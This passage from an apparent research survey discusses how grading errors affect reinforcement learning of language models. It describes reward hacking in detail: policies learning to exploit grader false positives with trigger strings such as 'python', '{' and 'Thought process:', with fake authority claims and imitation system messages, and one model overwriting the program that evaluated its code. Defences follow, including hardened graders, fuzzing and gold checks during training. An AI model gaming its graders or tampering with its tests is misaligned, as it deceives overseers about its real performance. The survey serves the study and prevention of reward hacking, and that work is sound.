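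A stronger policy might also find exploits that nobody has listed. Lyu and colleagues counted only responses that matched 14 known patterns, and their detectors skipped any response with a filled answer box or real mathematical work. The detectors would have missed a plausible but wrong solution written to persuade the grader, and probably the code-like text in *Gaia2*. All the policies had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Free-form answers in law or medicine offer many more ways to write something that sounds right.

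The experiment made exploitation easier in one respect than it would be in some real set-ups. When a response had no boxed answer, the grader received its last 1,000 characters, so a bare "Thought process:" could earn a reward. With the answer extraction that Ma and colleagues use for General-Verifier, a policy would have to learn to put the phrase in a box, which an untrained model presumably does even less often.

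The evidence suggests that exploitation is a realistic risk in long runs on hard questions with a generative grader, and a smaller risk in short runs that start from an instruction-trained model. A developer can estimate the risk from known patterns before training by sampling answers from the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of questions, about 5% of the number the policy would write in one training run. That sample is large enough to find every pattern likely to take hold within 300 steps. But a pattern that never appears in the sample could still have an exposure of up to 0.19, in which case the timing formula predicts it could take hold after about 1,500 steps.

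## How much grading error training can tolerate

Most of a grader's mistakes are unrelated to exploit patterns. It may allow too much rounding on one question and miss an equivalent unit on another. Researchers disagree about how much error of this kind a training run can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that inverting the rewards of 20% of answer groups lowered accuracy by less than a point. Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) cut a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6% by adding one flaw to an otherwise perfect checker. These results conflict much less if we separate random errors from errors that a policy can learn to cause.

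### What random errors do to the update

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let $F$ be the false positive rate, $N$ the false negative rate and $r^*$ the reward a perfect checker would give, either 1 or 0. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = F + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - F - N$$

A wrong answer earns the false positive rate $F$ on average, and a correct one earns the checker's recall, $F + J$. If a share $a$ of the group is correct, the group's average reward is $F + Ja$. Subtracting this from an answer's average reward leaves $J(r^* - a)$, where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The false positive rate cancels out, leaving the perfect checker's signal multiplied by $J$. With $J = 0.5$, the signal keeps its direction but is half as strong. With $J = 0$ it vanishes, and with a negative $J$ it reverses,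 so training favours wrong answers.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, this makes the difference between the expected advantages of correct and wrong answers

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = F + Ja$$

where $q$ is the share of answers the checker accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this expression and use it to model how the share $p$ of wrong answers changes during training:

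$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial grading errors, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

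However, training may take a very long time to reach the same final accuracy. In the model, $p$ eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it rejects some. Cutting the remaining errors by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 10 times as many steps in the first case and about 100 times as many in the second. Gupta and Joshi point out that if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the final accuracy itself depends on $J$.

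### Comparing a rule with a language model

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a checker by these two error rates. In its MATH-500 test, quoted earlier, the rule-based checker has a $J$ of 1 − 0.104, or about 0.90. The language model has a $J$ of 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50, so the rule-based checker's signal is nearly twice as strong on mathematics.

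In general science, the Hugging Face rules accepted 47% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones, so their $J$ is about 0.47. A language model with a $J$ of 0.50 would do slightly better if its error rates were no worse in science than in mathematics. It would clearly beat the Verl rules, which accepted 35% of correct answers, but would not beat the Qwen-Math rules, which accepted 58%.

GRPO complicates the comparison because it divides by the standard deviation. The table gives the difference in expected advantage between correct and wrong answers when the policy gets 10%, 50% or 90% of its answers right.

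| Checker | $J$ | 10% right | 50% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Rule, mathematics | 0.90 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Language model | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Rule, general science | 0.47 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

On questions the policy usually fails, the science rule gives the stronger signal despite its lower $J$. The few answers it accepts are nearly all correct and earn large advantages, whereas the language model also accepts a third of the many wrong answers. On questions the policy usually gets right, the language model does better because the rule rejects more than half of a mostly correct group. The gap on hard questions is smaller in small groups, because the rule often accepts nothing and the group then provides no signal. With eight answers and a 10% success rate, the figures are about 1.1 for the rule and 0.9 for the language model.

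The formula also shows when a hybrid grader is worthwhile. If the language model checks only the answers that the rule rejects, with the same error rates, $J$ falls from 0.90 to 0.65 on mathematics but rises from 0.47 to 0.58 in science. A better second stage, with the 86% recall and roughly 2% false positives that General-Verifier achieved on extracted mathematics answers, would raise $J$ to about 0.97 on mathematics and 0.91 in science.

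### Experiments with flipped rewards

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using 374 problems with three unit tests each. The model wrote 16 programs per problem. With a fixed probability, the researchers swapped passes and failures in the test results for all 16 at once. They redrew these errors each time a problem came up. The score is the average share of unit tests passed on 90 other problems, measured without errors and averaged over two late evaluations and several runs.

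| Groups inverted | $J$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, so the average signal shrinks in proportion to $J$. The scores fit the prediction that the model still learns as long as $J$ is clearly positive. They don't establish that a 20% rate is safe, because the 95% confidence interval for the loss at that rate extends to 2.9 points.

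How errors are spread across groups of answers also matters. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards for 10% of individual answers, the best score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they inverted 10% of whole groups and 0.900 without errors. Inverting individual rewards leaves only about 19% of 16-answer groups intact, compared with 90% when whole groups are inverted. It also rewards some wrong answers in groups where every answer is wrong, whereas inverting such a group as a whole has no effect because its rewards stay equal. Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between rule failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

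Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested similarly high error rates in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and Xie's team flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50%, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. The low starting score probably reflects badly formatted answers as well as wrong ones, so part of the gain may have come from learning the format. Plesner and colleagues raise the same concern about their own runs, in which the penalty for missing code was free of errors.

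Other experiments found larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025). Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drift, but omitted the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with artificial errors and found that sampling more answers per question did not close the gap with error-free training. This result doesn't refute a prediction about unlimited training, but developers can only train for a limited time.

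Replacing the tests with a language model had a much greater effect than moderate random errors. Plesner and colleagues had graders read each program and predict whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the best score was 0.704, and the policy's score soon declined while the reward kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each grader was used in only one run, and their error rates were measured on programs from different policies, so the comparison can't show which property of the smaller grader made its policy worse. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which graders with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training. If such a grader made random errors equally often in both directions, its $J$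 could be as high as 0.62, and the policy should have improved.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues used sums with exact answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that they could start with a perfect checker and add errors one at a time. They trained two base models for up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. The table shows accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

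| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
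| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the grader accepted a random half of all wrong answers, the trained model scored 3 to 6 points lower. When it accepted every answer that contained "python", the model lost its ability to do the task, although hardly any answers contained the word at first and so the initial false positive rate was very low. A model can make a systematic error more frequent by producing whatever triggers it, whereas the rate of random errors stays fixed.

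The two words had different effects because the policy behaved differently to earn each reward. It earned the reward for "Certainly" by putting the word in front of otherwise sound working, so nearly every answer received the same reward and learning stalled. It earned the reward for "python" by writing code and inventing the output, for example −33.05 for a sum that equals 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are better than the rest of their group and negative if they are worse.

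They then trained OLMo with each of 51 three-token phrases as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" produced a policy that repeated its instructions over and over. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage, such as "to the result", made accuracy plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually stopped appearing without doing harm, consistent with the earlier finding that a policy must write an exploit often enough for training to reinforce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and the flaw had no effect on it.

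The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how learnable errors affect training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct result with versions that accepted them only above it or only below it. The one-sided versions made fewer initial mistakes, but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to overshoot or undershoot. A high false negative rate, in contrast, can overstate the harm to training. A checker that rejected every answer in English had a false negative rate near 100% and thus a $J$ near zero, but it only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector.

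A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" earned the reward half the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally, probably because an honest answer earns more reward on average once the policy solves more than half of the questions.

### A lenient reward and a harmless grader

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a less artificial flaw than a single trigger word, one that a designer might introduce unintentionally. The models explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, and code could compute exactly which ones had decided the outcome. The true score rewarded an explanation for citing all of the deciding features and penalised it for citing others.

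The lenient reward measured only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowers that score, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one case, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. After 150 steps, the lenient reward was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised it to 0.871. A different lenient reward, which checked only that the explanation included every deciding feature, led to the same padding and a true score of 0.692.

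Arunkumar and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Haiku, identify which features an explanation cited, while a program calculated the score as before. The policy trained this way reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. In separate checks without training, the reward using the language model preferred the worse of two explanations 9% of the time and the first lenient reward did so about 21% of the time, though the two figures come from different sets of requests. The reward using the language model also tended to score explanations slightly too low. A constant error in the score does little harm because comparing answers within a group removes it, just as $F$ cancels in the formula. One reward that used an outdated version of the access rules gave a policy an average score of 0.458, while the policy's true score was 0.840.

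This is evidence that a language model can be a safe grader for a narrow task, but it comes from one grader in one run, and that grader extracted facts instead of judging whether an answer was right. The harm from leniency is better established. In ten further comparisons with different software and models, training on the first lenient reward always led to a lower true score than training on the exact reward, and the difference was clear in seven. The loss was about 0.22 in the original experiments and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the later ones, and the team could not explain why it varied so much.

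The study also shows why error rates from different papers are hard to compare. When Arunkumar and colleagues randomly changed whether each feature counted as cited, a 15% error rate lowered the true score to 0.678, below its starting point. But with ten features, a 15% error rate per feature alters about 80% of scores.

### Errors tied to particular questions

Some grading errors are systematic but give the policy nothing it can reuse. For example, a wrong program that passes one problem's incomplete tests rarely helps with the next problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison between the original unit tests for a set of Python problems and a stricter version. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.2 points, and the false positives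 did not spread during 800 training steps.

A wrong reference answer has a similarly local effect. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own wrong answers as references. When every reference was wrong in this way, accuracy was 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. But Gupta and Joshi report that replacing 10% of the references lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points on average. Heavy corruption therefore does much more harm than a few mistakes. Even the heavily corrupted data was not entirely wrong, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references turned out to be correct.

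Most of the dispute comes from comparing these different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues and Lv and colleagues mostly injected random flips, which a policy can't learn to cause. Zhu and Kang corrupted the reference answers, so correct answers to those questions were always marked wrong. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed only when a trigger worked on every question.

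### Dependence on the base model

Separating the errors doesn't explain why models respond so differently to the same random errors. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model tolerated flips on 40% of questions, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which completely random rewards, with a $J$ of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise notes that the gains from noisy and random rewards did not transfer to them.

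One explanation for Qwen's gains from spurious rewards is that it had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Another is that training amplifies useful habits the model already has, whatever the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes the difference between the two model families to pretraining, since Qwen2.5-Math had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen. The amount of grading error a Qwen model tolerates on an old mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence about other models or subjects.

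### Which error costs more

Researchers also disagree about whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. At a $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives more damaging on GSM8K. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, random false positives harmed Qwen more, while random false negatives harmed OLMo more. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two rates, but their experiment can't be used to tell which error is worse, because swapping the rates barely changes the distribution of advantages.

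The policy's accuracy may explain part of the disagreement. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers and one that rejects half of all correct answers both have a $J$ of 0.5 if they make no other errors. When 20% of answers are correct, the expected advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by about 1.0 with the first checker and 1.7 with the second. When 80% are correct, the figures swap. False positives should therefore do more harm on hard questions and false negatives more on easy ones. That fits Rad and colleagues' low-scoring policy and OLMo's high final accuracy, but not Qwen's result, since Qwen also ended above 80%.

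The evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives is clearer when the policy can learn the grader's errors. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, policies usually avoided systematic false negatives by changing their format or language, and they kept improving at the task. Systematic false positives weakened the incentive to improve.

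## Whether graders can be made hard to game

Random errors mostly slow training, so attempts to harden graders focus on the false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. The easiest remedy is to delete the question from the grader's prompt, but this works only when the grader can judge answers without it, and even then some strings still trigger false positives.

### Training on empty answers

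Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 labelled answers used to train the Tencent grader. They drew 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as one beginning "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". These sentences contain no answer, so they labelled all 20,000 as wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples and called the new graders Master-RM. The table compares them with the Tencent grader on the ten empty answers, agreement with people, and VerifyBench-Hard.

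| Grader | Average false positive rate | Worst | Kappa with people | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent grader, 7B | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

The added examples were full English sentences and included none of the ten test strings. The smaller Master-RM still rejected all ten essentially every time on four of the five datasets, including the punctuation marks and the foreign words for "solution". It didn't become too strict either. Its accuracy and macro F1 on VerifyBench-Hard imply that it accepted 72% of correct responses and 11% of wrong ones, compared with 67% and 11% for the Tencent grader.

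The added examples account for less of this robustness than a comparison with GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B suggests. The Tencent grader, which has the same base model, prompt and original 160,000 examples, already accepted only 1.1% of empty answers. Most of the remaining improvement came on NaturalReasoning, where the average acceptance rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Still, the remedy requires only 20,000 calls to a cheap model and slightly longer fine-tuning, and it does not raise the cost of each verdict.

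Zhao and colleagues do not report any test of Master-RM as a reward. The only reinforcement learning run they describe in detail is the one that collapsed with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. They also leave for later work phrases at the end of a solution, such as a remark that the policy has checked its result. This is a serious omission because such phrases resemble the vague assertions of correctness that fooled most of the weaker graders in Huang and colleagues' tests.

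Li, Wu and Liu tested a similar remedy in training, according to Gupta and Joshi. They fine-tuned their grader on the tokens that their search method, AdvJudge-Zero, had found. Over ten seeds, the mean number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuned graders prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a new search found more tokens, which the fine-tuned graders accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

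Whether a policy could exploit those tokens depends on the questions. If a grader accepts 20% of all answers, a token it accepts 8.75% of the time earns less reward than average, and training makes it rarer. A token it accepts 31% of the time earns slightly more than average and could spread, at least slowly. Hardening seems to have removed most of the danger for the one pairing of policy and grader tested, but probably not all of it on hard questions.

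### Graders that output only a verdict

The xVerify graders resisted deceptive answers better than any others in Huang and colleagues' tests, although Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed them to score benchmarks, not to prevent gaming. They trained the graders on 36,941 of the responses that 19 models gave to questions from 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using different prompts, and people checked the harder mathematics and the cases where the two labels differed.

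The team then expanded the set of examples to 43,204 by rewriting mathematical answers in equivalent forms, replacing option letters with numerals, and applying more than 1,000 patterns of rewording and punctuation to the sentence that states the final answer. None of these variations is an empty or deceptive answer. The team fine-tuned 14 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to read a whole response and output only whether it is correct. The varied wording may have taught these graders to ignore the text around an answer, but the team did not test that.

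Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version in training, as the second stage of a hybrid grader. They trained the same policy on the same DeepScaleR problems as in the run where it had exploited their own grader. At the seven checkpoints they report, over 550 steps, the reward never exceeded GPT-4o's gold check by more than 0.004, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best of their other runs on the same data.

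One run of this length without failure is limited evidence. It ended only about 100 steps after the earlier run had begun to fail, and the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model had also completed its run without failing. Lyu and colleagues tested xVerify harder by starting with policies that already wrote exploit patterns. No policy exploited the half-billion-parameter version in any of six runs. That version accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, so even a pattern that made up 4% of answers would receive about 0.04 rewards per step, far below the 1.92 at which patterns began to take hold in the main runs.

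The drawback is that xVerify misses more of the difficult equivalences because it doesn't reason in writing. Its recall on the mathematics answers that rule-based graders had rejected was 78%, against 86% for General-Verifier, which does. The two were nearly level on MATH, at 92% and 93%, but on DeepScaleR xVerify's recall was 65% and General-Verifier's was 80%. The graders also had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

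This loss hardly matters in a hybrid grader for mathematics, because the rules recognise most correct answers by themselves. The combined recall was 98.1% with xVerify and 98.8% with General-Verifier. The loss would matter more in general science, where the rules accept only 47% of correct answers. If the two graders kept the same recall there, the hybrid would leave about 12% of correct answers unrewarded with xVerify and 7% with General-Verifier. Resistance to gaming still looks worth that loss, because policies can often learn to avoid false negatives by changing how they write. The case for xVerify rests more on this resistance than on accuracy. Gupta and Joshi note that it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward, despite being far more accurate at classifying answers.

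### Graders that reason at length

ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* argues the opposite, that detailed written reasoning makes a grader harder to exploit. But its test on 456 difficult examples measured only the grader's accuracy, not its resistance to deceptive answers.

Reasoning can go wrong under attack. Huang and colleagues' grader, for example, reasoned its way to accepting "{" as a correct answer. But their tests also give ByteDance some support. They included four of DeepSeek's distilled models, which reason at length. DeepSeek built the two smaller ones on Qwen's mathematics models and the two larger ones on Qwen's general models. The table pairs each with the instruction-tuned Qwen model from the same line and shows how often each model accepted deceptive answers.

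| Parameters | Qwen, average | Distilled, average | Qwen, worst type | Distilled, worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.7% | 12.3% | 77.9% | 25.5% |
| 7B | 22.8% | 8.6% | 61.6% | 42.9% |
| 14B | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| 32B | 2.6% | 1.8% | 16.6% | 7.0% |

The models that reason at length did better at every size, both on average and on their worst type of answer. The Qwen models may write some reasoning too, so this mostly compares long reasoning with short. The smallest distilled model also became easier to fool after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it to reason more concisely, which fits this pattern, although they changed the prompt as well.

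Long reasoning therefore probably helps a generative grader, but it doesn't prevent all gaming. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model accepted empty symbols 7.0% of the time, more than three times as often as its Qwen counterpart. Both tested versions of xVerify, which have at most a tenth as many parameters, accepted them only 0.2% of the time. ByteDance used reinforcement learning to train its grader to reason. This may work better than reasoning that wasn't trained for grading, but no published test compares the two under attack. Written reasoning also takes more computing time, and it nearly tripled the training time in the TinyV experiments.

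### Blocking known patterns by rule

A developer who discovers that a grader accepts "{" can write a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of their runs on hard questions. Each repeat used the same grader, starting policy and random seed as the original, but added a rule that denied reward to one pattern.

In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the grader accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

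They had recorded predictions for all four runs. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern took hold in three of them, and the false positive rate alone predicted none. Exposure was wrong for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, where it predicted that an imitation system message would take hold next. The grader accepted that message 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of all answers, so the message had an average advantage of only about 0.09. A claim of authority, which the grader accepted 61% of the time, had an advantage of about 0.8 and took hold instead.

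Rules that cover a whole class of answers should work better than rules against single strings. The style check in *Gaia2* and the penalty for a missing final answer in General-Verifier's set-up both cover a whole class. Lyu and colleagues showed the need for such rules by deliberately building a grader that accepted every unboxed answer. The policy was exploiting it by step 150, after about 300 rewards.

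Requiring a boxed answer is not enough by itself, since Huang and colleagues' grader received "{" as an extracted answer. A stricter rule, requiring a number whenever the reference is a number, would have stopped all 14 patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where every reference was a whole number. But a rule-based checker is usually good enough for those questions anyway. If the reference is a sentence about contract law, it is hard to write a rule that excludes empty answers without also excluding some correct ones.

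### Testing a grader before training

Developers can also audit graders for weaknesses before choosing one. Exposure lets them compare graders for a specific policy. Suppose a policy gives 256 answers per step and writes "{" and "Thought process:" 4% of the time each. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader, "{" would earn about 8.7 rewards per step. With Qwen3.8-27B, the more rewarding of the two patterns would earn about 0.15. A developer with these figures would choose Qwen3.8-27B without training anything. All the audits in Lyu and colleagues' study took about 12 hours on a small GPU, while the main experiment took about 175 GPU hours.

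An audit of this kind covers only the strings on its list. Fuzzing, a standard software-testing method, automatically generates many varied inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to programs that check mathematics, code and structured commands. Each test case goes to two checkers, one with known bugs and one stricter. Cases that pass the buggy checker but fail the stricter one show what a policy could exploit.

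The buggy mathematics checker accepted the first number it found anywhere in a response and passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and narrowing the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero on the same cases. A simple search guided only by the reward found a way to cheat within four attempts in all 100 trials, though it chose from a fixed pool of answer templates.

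Ray also tested Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text without a marked final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could parse only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. Ray warns that strictness can increase false negatives when several formats are valid.

These tests concern programs, and the method is harder to apply to a language-model grader because there is usually no strict version to compare it with. Empty answers are an exception, since anyone generating them already knows they are wrong. AdvJudge-Zero uses this, and because it adapts to the grader, it is a better test than a fixed list. Testing a grader on plausible wrong answers in law or biology still requires trusted labels.

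### Checking the reward during training

If testing misses a weakness, a gold check can reveal it once the policy starts to exploit it. Huang and colleagues detected a failure this way on DeepScaleR, and it also occurred on their other training sets. Their own grader's reward diverged from the gold check after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science questions in WebInstruct-verified, where the gap reached about 0.2. Checking only at the end of training, or only on mathematics, would have missed the earliest warning.

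Such checks require far fewer verdicts than grading every answer. Huang and colleagues' policy generated 8,192 answers per step, or about 4.5 million over 550 steps. A gold check of 1,000 answers every 50 steps would need 11,000 verdicts, about one for every 400 answers. With so few verdicts, it is practical to use a much stronger model, or even people for a smaller sample.

The gold check must not share the grader's weaknesses. GPT-4o accepts some reasoning openers as answers on about half of GSM8K problems, so a policy that learned to write them could raise both its reward and its score on the gold check. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges, without reference answers, and produced text that also fooled the gold judge. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by using a rule-based gold check, which agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 responses. Developers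 training on free-form answers could include some numerical questions that can be checked by rule, but the policy might game the grader only on the free-form questions.

Once the gap appears, a developer can stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint, or use the trusted check to supply the reward on some steps. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried the second option with their flawed arithmetic checkers. With a perfect checker on every tenth step, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger. If the trusted check is an expensive model, using it for half of all steps removes most of the reason for having a cheap grader.

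*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes projected audit correction, a method for using fewer trusted labels more efficiently. It takes correctness labels for some of the responses and uses them to correct the training update itself. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple problems where each choice immediately earns a reward. A language model has far more possible responses than a bandit has choices, so the correction may need many more labels to work.

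A policy's activations can also give warning of gaming. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Wu and Tang found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this shortcut, and reduced the advantage of answers that scored high on it. The hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, while the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the policy's activations, which its developer has, but the experiment covered one kind of exploit and did not involve a grader reading answers.

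### Updating the grader along with the policy

All the graders described so far stay fixed while the policy changes. *Cooper* (2025) instead updates both in the same training step. A reward model scores each answer using the question and the reference, GRPO updates the policy from those scores as usual, and the reward model is then updated too.

The idea addresses a weakness of the other remedies. Searching again can find new strings that a hardened grader accepts, and blocking one pattern leads a policy to another. Patterns in Lyu and colleagues' main runs were rewarded at least 234 times before they took hold, usually over dozens of steps. A grader that learned from each step would have many chances to start rejecting a pattern before it spread.

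Updating the grader during training would make it harder to game only if the new labels came from a source that recognises the exploited pattern as wrong. If the grader labels its own examples, or a teacher with the same weakness does, the update can reinforce the mistake. Rules can supply trusted labels when the answer is a number, but free-form answers would need labels from people or a stronger model. Updating the grader also makes training harder to monitor, because a rising reward may come from a more lenient grader as well as from a better policy. A separate check against trusted labels would still be necessary.

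### Remedies tested on one kind of error

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Methods that correct the training update for known error rates are an example. One version, from Cai and colleagues, needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates by having a small model check about 10% of the answers that rules reject. When the rules rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

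The same correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. No study in the survey tested it on false positives that the policy could learn to trigger. There is little reason to expect it to help, because it assumes a fixed error rate, and a policy that exploits a grader raises that rate.

Evidence for defences against exploitable false positives is also limited. The survey lists seven studies that tested one during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. In five, the grader was a checking program or a model that scores individual reasoning steps. The other two, Huang and colleagues' xVerify run and Li, Wu and Liu's test of hardened graders, used a language model to judge whole answers to mathematics problems. No study in the survey showed a single remedy working against random errors,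 systematic errors and exploitable false positives together.
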